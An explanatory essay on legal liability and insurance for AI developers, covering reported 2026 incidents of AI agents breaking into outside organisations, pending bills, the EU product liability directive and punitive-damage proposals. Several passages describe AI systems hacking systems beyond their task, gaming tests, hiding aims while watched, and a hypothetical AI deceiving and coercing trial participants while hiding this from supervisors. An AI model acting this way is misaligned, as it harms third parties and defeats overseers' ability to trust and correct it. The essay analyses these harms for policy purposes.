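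Dickinson Wright lists further incidents. Independent researchers linked OpenAI's agents to an attack in May on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, which temporarily had to stop accepting new users. OpenAI said it was investigating. Agents also targeted an Australian government website containing health information, and OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

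The first costs fell on the organisations whose systems the agents attacked, since they had to investigate and repair the damage. OpenAI may have paid some of them privately. Dickinson Wright knew of two lawsuits against OpenAI by early November, and neither came from an organisation that it names as a victim:

- Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's laws on computer fraud and unfair competition. OpenAI is contesting the case.
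- Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked for a court order to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. Such an order could make OpenAI more careful, but it would not compensate anyone.

Existing law fits these incidents badly. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets anyone who loses at least $5,000 sue a hacker, but the hacker must have acted intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to attack Hugging Face. Product liability normally covers products that a company sells or distributes, so it may not cover a model that the company hadn't released. The remaining option is to sue for negligence, but if the victim mainly lost staff time, courts may treat that as a purely financial loss, which negligence law often doesn't compensate.

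A developer can't avoid liability by blaming the software. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, and a California law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

The incidents led OpenAI to slow development and hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards. These delays may have given it more reason to prevent another breach than any lawsuit has so far, much as Exxon's clean-up bill gave shipowners more reason to prevent spills than lawsuits did.

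### What lawmakers have proposed

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the US Senate, September 2025 | Victims could sue over defective AI in federal court |
| Trump America AI Act | Senate discussion draft, March 2026 | Victims could sue developers for negligence or under strict liability |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the US House, July 2026 | Developers would report incidents and accept outside checks |
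| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in the US Senate, October 2026 | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents |
| CLAIM Act | Draft by a House member, October 2026 | Third parties could sue developers more easily |
| California and New York frontier-AI laws | California's in force, New York's from January 2027 | Developers must publish safety plans and report incidents |
| EU revised Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 | Injured people can claim without proving fault |
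| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have made fault easier to prove |

The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would declare AI systems to be products. Victims could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn or broken promises about the product, or under strict liability. A business that deployed the system could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. If the developer had gone bankrupt, victims could sue the deployer instead, which would partly solve the judgment-proof problem.

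The act would also cancel terms in user agreements that unreasonably limit the developer's liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated contract makes its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Someone who didn't sign such a contract can still sue the developer, but the contract can determine whether the developer or its customer ends up paying.

After the hacking incidents, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act to deal with the problem of intent. A developer would be liable if it had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). The bill is essentially a negligence rule with criminal penalties.

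The House draft of October 7 is Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) also described it as draft legislation, so it is at an even earlier stage than the AI LEAD Act.

The Trump America AI Act, proposed by Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, would allow damages for the widest range of harms, covering financial harm and psychological anguish as well as injury and property damage. It would also repeal Section 230 two years after the Act became law (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026)).

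### Duties to report and duties to pay

Several of the measures would not compensate anyone. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would require companies that train the most capable models to publish information about those models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent checks. The Act grew out of a longer draft. That draft's *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) list civil penalties and court orders for developers that fail to comply. California's and New York's frontier laws work in a similar way.

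Under these laws, a developer that publishes its plan, passes its audits and then causes $10bn of harm owes nothing for that harm. It could face a penalty for missing a reporting deadline, even if nobody was harmed. Such penalties give developers a reason to comply with the rules, but do not make them bear the expected cost of an accident.

An incident report may still help victims win compensation by showing that a developer knew of a danger. Victims can also argue that reasonable care included a safeguard required by statute.

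A "duty of care" can also be weaker than the term suggests. Under the one that Senate negotiators discussed in September 2026, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The same proposal would let the federal government block unsafe models and override some state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

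The override could affect victims more than the duty would. If Congress blocked ordinary tort claims along with state AI laws, and created no federal right to sue in their place, it would shield developers from liability. Other proposals would do so explicitly. The RISE Act, which Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some claims over tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published details of how their models work.

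State legislatures, by contrast, have mostly been moving toward more liability. They have considered new rights to sue over harms such as deepfakes, even though a December 2025 presidential order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk*).

### Strict liability in Europe

Of the laws adopted so far, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closest to a new liability regime for AI. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers companies along the distribution chain and anyone who substantially modifies a system, according to Mondaq. Member states had until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. The directive also ends countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for identical defective items.

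It covers less than OPA 90, however. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for property or data that they use only for work. In many countries, a producer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could help a developer whose model behaves in a way nobody predicted.

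In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to complement the EU's product liability rules. It would have helped victims prove fault by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume, in some cases, that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside the product liability rules must therefore rely on each country's own law.

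### How much insurance developers can buy

Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, published two main exclusion forms in January 2026. The broader one excludes generative AI from cover for both bodily injury and advertising injury, which includes claims such as defamation. The narrower one leaves physical harm covered. According to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had each asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion immediately.

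More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers with approval don't have to use the exclusions, and many current policies still cover AI without mentioning it. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under such policies (Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a report from The Wall Street Journal).

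Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI, but CSIS puts the highest limits at $25m to $50m per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300m of cover in total, less than a third of what a single tanker normally has for oil pollution alone. If OpenAI caused a $10bn accident, its reported insurance would pay for at most 3% of the damage.

Insurers are less worried about one large claim than about thousands at once. An Aon executive said the industry could absorb a $400m or $500m loss at a single company. But if 5,000 businesses use the same model and one fault costs each of them $1m on the same day, the total is $5bn. Spreading the risk across many customers doesn't help when the same fault hits them all. Insurers also lack data on how often AI losses happen and can't easily see how a customer uses AI, as CSIS points out, whereas Michigan's fuel-tank insurers had neither problem.

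CSIS therefore recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Some people in the AI industry have called for one too. CSIS wants to make AI safer and easier to adopt, but a backstop with flat charges would do little for safety.

### Cover compared with what developers own

Anthropic filed the first detailed public account of its finances on October 26, 2026, when it applied to sell shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies going public must have their annual accounts audited, but their figures for part of a year are usually unaudited.

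| Figure | Amount | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6bn | From annual accounts, which an auditor must check |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3bn | Part-year figure, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic's net loss, first half of 2026 | $80.7bn | Part-year figure, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic's money on hand | $131bn | A blogger's reading of the filing, probably unaudited |
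| Anthropic's possible market value | $1.5tn to $2tn | Press reports |
| OpenAI's insurance | About $300m | Press reports |
| Character.ai's assets | $50m to $100m | The company's own estimate in court papers |

The revenue figures come from IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, and the net loss also appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Almost all of the loss is an accounting effect of the company's rising value, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it is less alarming than it looks. The market value comes from International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. That value would probably collapse after the kind of accident whose victims would need the money.

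If the $131bn figure is right, Anthropic could pay for a $10bn accident without insurance. It has already agreed to pay $1.5bn from its own funds to settle a copyright case. For a company this rich, the checks an insurer might make matter more than the payout. Insurers may not check thoroughly at current coverage limits, which are below Trout's $100m threshold.

Even Anthropic could be judgment-proof after a much larger accident. By thezvi's count, it has committed to spend roughly $800bn on computing. Those commitments are not debts until they fall due, but suppliers could claim damages if it failed and broke its contracts. Suppose Anthropic went bankrupt with $131bn left, owing $200bn to victims and $300bn to suppliers. If all the claims ranked equally, as unsecured claims generally do in American bankruptcy, the victims would receive about $52bn and bear the other $148bn themselves.

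## Judging which findings carry over to AI

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is too new to have an accident record, so predictions about whether liability would make AI developers more careful have to rely on evidence from older industries, where liability's effects ranged from large to none. Six conditions seem to matter most to whether it works: the injurer can pay, victims can trace the harm, firms know which precautions work, small accidents share causes with large ones, insurers can price the risk, and the activity can't easily move elsewhere.

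### Ability to pay

Most of the evidence for this condition comes from two findings. In Texas, compulsory bonds changed how small producers behaved but hardly affected the largest ones. After the *Bestfoods* ruling, pollution rose mainly at financially weak subsidiaries.

For an accident costing tens of billions of dollars or less, the leading AI developers look more like BP than like a small Texas oil producer in their ability to pay. In 2025, Trout assessed whether developers could pay a liability of $20bn, which is about the most commercial insurance any single company has. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic's share-sale filing suggests that Anthropic could now pay.

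The person who directly causes harm with AI may be unable to pay damages. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that terrorists who used AI to build a weapon would be liable, but would probably have no assets a court could reach. In such cases, liability can help prevent the harm only through its effect on the developer. Whether the developer is liable may vary by state, just as states differ on when gun makers must pay for shootings.

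### Tracing the harm to a developer

This condition rests more on theory than on measurement, because in most of the industries studied it is obvious who caused the harm. For example, a leaking fuel tank is usually under its owner's petrol station.

AI harms vary much more in how easily they can be traced. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face, so nobody has to prove whose model it was. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model.

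Several companies may also share responsibility. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is a fairly clear defendant, but the law on the American developer's share of the liability is unsettled.

Knowing whose model caused the harm doesn't prove that the developer was careless, either. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to establish liability easily.

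### Precautions nobody has invented yet

The clearest successes in older industries involved precautions that everyone understood. Michigan station owners removed old steel tanks, Texas producers plugged exhausted wells, and factory owners put guards over blades.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. A developer can test for dangerous abilities, restrict what an agent can access, or delay a release until better tools exist, but no known precaution reduces the risk from AI as reliably as a double hull reduces the risk of a tanker spill.

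The choice between negligence and strict liability therefore matters more for AI than it did for fuel tanks. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, compares a developer to a driver who hits a pedestrian. Under negligence, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects them likewise to ask whether a developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all.

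Courts can demand more than common practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. That case, however, involved a precaution that already existed. Studies of the older industries offer little evidence of how strongly strict liability pushes firms to invent new precautions, because they mostly measured whether firms adopted known ones.

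Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence law may even discourage developers from investigating a danger, because records of the investigation could later help a plaintiff. They suggest that legislatures could require such investigations or count them as evidence of care.

### Small failures and disasters

Small accidents were a poor guide to large ones at chemical plants and offshore pipelines, but small and large AI failures may be more likely to share a cause. An agent that breaks into a computer to score better on a test and one that shuts down a power grid could both be pursuing a goal in a way their developers never intended, and better training might prevent both. Other small AI failures are less informative about large ones. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues expect mistakes caused by a lack of ability to become rarer as models improve, while harm from systems with the wrong goals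 may grow. A fall in the number of wrong answers from chatbots would therefore be weak evidence about the risk from a capable agent that ignores its instructions.

The link could also fail in a way that has no parallel in oil. A capable enough model might behave well while inspectors are watching and hide its real aims until it had a chance to do much more harm. There would then be no small accidents to learn from.

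### Pricing without a loss record

Unlike Michigan's fuel-tank insurers, AI insurers have few past claims to learn from, and the systems they insure keep changing. Trout expects them to work around the missing data by studying how a system could fail, as nuclear insurers' engineers do. Premiums wouldn't have to be accurate to make clients more careful. An insurer could overestimate a risk tenfold, as long as it lowered the premium when the client took the right precaution, but it would have to know what that precaution is.

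Insurers currently mostly avoid covering the largest risks. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

### Moving the work elsewhere

An oil company can't move its oilfield abroad, but after OPA 90 Shell sent its tankers to other countries' ports. AI development is closer to shipping because it can move. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that strong liability in one country could push developers into others. They would still owe damages to people they hurt in the first country, but victims might struggle to collect if the developers kept few assets there. A treaty requiring countries to enforce each other's judgments would help, though Weil doubts that it is feasible.

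A developer that wants American customers will probably keep some assets in America, which limits its ability to escape liability by moving abroad. It could more easily move risky work to a small company or a subsidiary with few assets, without leaving the country. If a government took over its country's leading developers, it could be immune from lawsuits. Even if it could be sued, Weil notes that officials respond more to politics than to damages.

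### A $10tn accident and a $500bn developer

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer worth $500bn has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10tn of harm. The expected harm is $10bn a year. A precaution costing $1bn a year would halve the chance, which would prevent $5bn of expected harm a year, a net gain to society of $4bn.

The developer can lose only the $500bn it has. Under strict liability, reducing the chance of that loss by 0.05 percentage points saves it an expected $250m a year, so it won't spend $1bn a year on the precaution. A negligence rule that required the precaution would raise the expected saving to $500m, which is still too little. For the precaution to pay for itself, the developer would need assets of $2tn under strict liability, or $1tn under negligence.

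Insurance can't close this gap. The developer would need $1.5tn of cover to reach $2tn, but Trout puts the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1tn.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

Nobody can collect $10tn after a disaster, so Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts charge the developer for the risk earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse. This charge would take the form of punitive damages, which the developer would pay on top of compensation for the victim's own loss.

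Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, illustrates this with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 people, who each lose $100,000. A jury finds that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn, which is an expected harm of $2bn. Split among the 100 victims, that would give each of them $20m in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

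For the $500bn developer, the harm it could never pay for is $9.5tn, or an average of $9.5bn a year. If there is a 5% chance each year of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit, punitive damages for each would have to be $9.5bn ÷ 0.05 = $190bn. If the precaution halves near misses as well as disasters, it saves the developer $4.75bn a year in expected punitive damages. Adding the original $250m brings the saving to $5bn, which equals society's gain.

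Weil is not consistent about the division by 0.05. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives this formula for the award to one plaintiff:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm that the developer could never pay for, *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total payable harm. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the disaster. Weil defines *C*ₜ as the harm expected beforehand, but later treats it as the harm the system actually caused.

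If the near miss does $1bn of harm to a single plaintiff, the harm expected beforehand was 5% of that, or $50m. Without its last fraction, the formula then gives an award of $190bn. If the jury uses the $1bn of actual harm instead, the award is $9.5bn. The developer then expects to pay $475m a year, a twentieth of what it should, and still has no reason to buy the precaution. The clinical trial example has the same gap, because it doesn't allow for the chance that the system would never have caused a harm that reached court.

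### Can the developer survive the award?

The rarer near misses are, the larger each award must be, and a developer can't pay more than it has.

| Yearly chance of a near miss | Award needed | Average yearly payment by a $500bn developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $95bn | $9.5bn |
| 5% | $190bn | $9.5bn |
| 1.9% | $500bn | $9.5bn |
| 1% | $950bn | $5bn |
| 0.2% | $4.75tn | $1bn |

Below 1.9% a year, the award would bankrupt the developer before covering the whole risk, but it could still have some effect. At 1%, a precaution that halves both near misses and disasters saves the developer $2.75bn a year, so the developer buys it. If the precaution prevents only disasters, it saves $500m, because even the reduced award would take nearly everything the developer has.

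The figures in the table are also optimistic. A company valued at $500bn may be unable to raise $190bn in cash just after its system has nearly caused a catastrophe. Liability this large would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. If half stayed hidden, the liability for each of the others would have to double to $380bn.

### Do near misses share causes with the disaster?

A developer that added a filter to stop every failure likely to end in a lawsuit would save $9.5bn a year in expected punitive damages, even if the filter did nothing to prevent the disaster. Weil acknowledges this danger, and the last fraction in the formula is meant to reduce it. If precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, that injury has an elasticity of 1. If they cut the risk of disaster by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2, and the punitive damages are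 correspondingly smaller.

Weil suggests estimating these numbers by testing whether a model can cause each kind of disaster, then how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the results would give a minimum for *N*, since there may be disasters that nobody thought to test for. Juries would have to judge the risk as it looked when the model was released.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not biased in one direction. This is true when errors cancel out over many cases, but there would be few cases, and experts disagree about AI risk by far more than a factor of ten. If juries commonly put the yearly risk at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award falls to $19bn and the developer skips the precaution. At 1%, the award rises to $1.9tn.

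American courts would also have to change the law. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far these can exceed compensation, whereas in the clinical trial punitive damages are 200 times compensation. Shavell and Polinsky argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the times when injurers escape liability, but courts have not followed them. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to adopt the AI proposal either, and puts more hope in legislatures.

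### Four views of what liability should do

Weil wants liability at the centre of AI policy. A Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk Weil gave in February lists the full set of proposals: strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

The best argument for strict liability is that the government needs less foresight. A regulator has to choose precautions before a system is released, when nobody knows which ones are enough. Under strict liability, the developer chooses them and pays if it is wrong, and a jury assesses the danger only after a specific failure. Weil prefers strict liability to a tax on AI because two systems of the same size can differ greatly in risk, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. But if the disaster comes without a warning, no jury ever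 considers the case, and Weil concedes that liability works badly if developers expect few near misses.

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement to it afterwards. Their strongest point is that a regulator can order the $1bn precaution whatever the developer is worth. They also note that lawsuits can take years or decades, and that most end in settlements, which create no new law. They add that the boldest developers will tend to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, which makes liability less likely to deter them.

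Weil answers that legislators could set the rules in advance, and that an insurer would involve a more cautious party in the decision. These proposals address delay and overconfidence fairly well, but not a $10tn loss that nobody can insure. Regulation also has a weakness in the example, since the regulator can require the $1bn precaution only if it knows the precaution exists. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that liability helps here, because it can push companies to do more than the rules require. They also think many separate courts are harder for an industry to influence than one agency.

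Trout would make the developer solely liable for catastrophic AI accidents, whether or not it was careless. Liability would be capped, and the developer would have to carry insurance up to that cap. The cap keeps the risk insurable, and Trout expects a few insurers sharing the risk to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. In the 2025 paper, Trout favours a specialised mutual that covers only the major developers' catastrophic risks, and would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it owns.

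The cap is hard to set. Trout wrote in 2024 that a cap far above $200bn would probably reduce AI development without making it more careful. But a $200bn cap would weaken the $500bn developer's incentive to take the precaution. Doing so would lower its premium by only $100m a year, compared with the $250m it would save with no cap and no insurance. By Trout's own principle, the cap should be well above what the developer could pay, and developers have grown a great deal since 2024. Weil objects more broadly that a cap on AI liability would do more damage than a cap on nuclear liability, because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe.

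Trout has also suggested that the government could charge developers a risk-based premium for disasters too large for insurers to cover. In the example, that premium would be $9.5bn a year, or $4.75bn with the precaution. Unlike Weil's remedy, the premium would not depend on a near miss, but the government would have to estimate the risk before anything had gone wrong.

The AI policy writer Dean Ball doubts that tort liability works well enough to rely on. Ball sees only weak evidence that it makes companies take precautions, and calls it wishful thinking to assume that negligence law will make AI companies take them. Ball also expects lawyers to stretch any law about catastrophes to cover ordinary business, and does not think juries should decide highly technical questions.

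Some of the evidence supports Ball. Caps on malpractice damages had almost no effect in the longest hospital study, and nobody knows how much of the fall in tanker spills was due to liability. The best results, for Texas wells and Michigan fuel tanks, came from compulsory bonds and risk-based premiums, not from lawsuits alone. But after *Bestfoods*, which changed only who could be liable, companies seem to have invested less in preventing pollution. Ball's objection is therefore stronger against negligence claims that an insurer pays in full than against strict liability for companies that must prove they can pay. Without liability, bystanders also bear the loss, though they could not have prevented it.

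### What to record before an AI liability law

If Congress made AI developers strictly liable for harm to third parties, perhaps ten companies would face most of the new liability, all starting on the same day. Each might replace its best model several times a year. Researchers could learn from such a law only if they had started collecting data well before it passed.

| What to record | What it measures | Main problem |
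|---|---|---|
| Break-ins and other harms above a fixed size, from victims' own records | Accidents | Victims may not notice, or not know that AI was involved |
| Number and length of tasks that agents carry out | Exposure | Developers may define a task differently |
| Results of one unchanging set of safety tests, run on every new model | Care | Models may recognise the tests |
| Time spent testing before release, safety spending, postponed releases | Care | Companies may relabel existing work |
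| Insurance limits, premiums and exclusions | Ability to pay | Contracts are confidential |
| Subsidiaries, training locations and terms in customer contracts | Shifting of risk | Companies may reorganise for other reasons |

Victims' records matter because the new reporting duties in California and New York will probably raise the number of incidents that developers report, much as Türkiye's safety law raised reported injuries. Even with good records, there may be too few incidents to detect a law's effect. If serious incidents ran at 20 a year and the law cut them by 30%, researchers would need about seven and a half years of data from before the law and the same from after it. The models at the end of those 15 years would have little in common with those at the start.

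A simple before-and-after comparison would also give the law credit for changes that developers made earlier, such as OpenAI's slowdown after the 2026 break-ins.

### Which comparisons are available

Comparing states, the usual method in US studies, would probably not reveal how liability affects AI developers. If a state with a tenth of the country's AI use adopts strict liability, a developer bears about a tenth of the extra cost that a national law would impose. If the developer responds by making its model safer, the model becomes safer in all fifty states. Accidents then fall equally everywhere, so a difference-in-differences study estimates no effect even though the law worked. Weil points out that strict liability gives a developer the same basic incentive in every state, which leaves researchers without a comparison group.

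Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would have this problem. The bill would make the developer liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. Researchers could learn more if developers switched off risky features only in Rhode Island, but this would be evidence that the bill reduced risky activity, not that it made developers take more care.

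Businesses that use AI offer better comparisons, because hospitals, banks and shops mostly work in one place:

- Insurers are adding AI exclusions to ordinary policies, and a new exclusion usually takes effect when a policy renews. A firm that renews in January may lose its cover eleven months before one that renews in December. As with the Texas bonds, researchers could check whether firms restrict their agents when they have to bear the losses themselves.
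- The EU directive's start date resembles the age limit for small planes. Researchers could compare products that the same company released shortly before and shortly after December 9, 2026, provided that companies did not rush releases to beat the date.
- The directive covers injuries to individuals but not losses to businesses, so a company's consumer products could be set against its business products. This would miss any improvement to a model that both use.

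If a liability law applied only above a size threshold, researchers could compare the developers it covered with those it didn't. Some duties in the EU AI Act have such a threshold, applying only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. If five of ten developers fell above the threshold, there would be 252 ways to choose the five, enough for a permutation test. But the five largest developers differ from the rest in almost every way that affects risk, and some companies would keep their models just below the threshold.

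Legislators could make the evidence much better at little cost by randomly choosing the month when each company's insurance requirement begins. The result would still be imprecise with ten developers, but it could be quite informative with several thousand businesses that use AI agents.

### What would stay unknown

None of these designs could measure the effect on the disaster itself. By the rule of three, showing that a developer's yearly risk was no higher than 0.05% would take 6,000 developer-years without a disaster, or 600 years for an industry of ten developers. Researchers might find that a liability law had led to longer testing, fewer break-ins and better scores on safety tests. But they couldn't tell whether it had also halved the chance of a $10tn accident, because they would have no past accidents from which to estimate how closely those improvements are connected to the risk.
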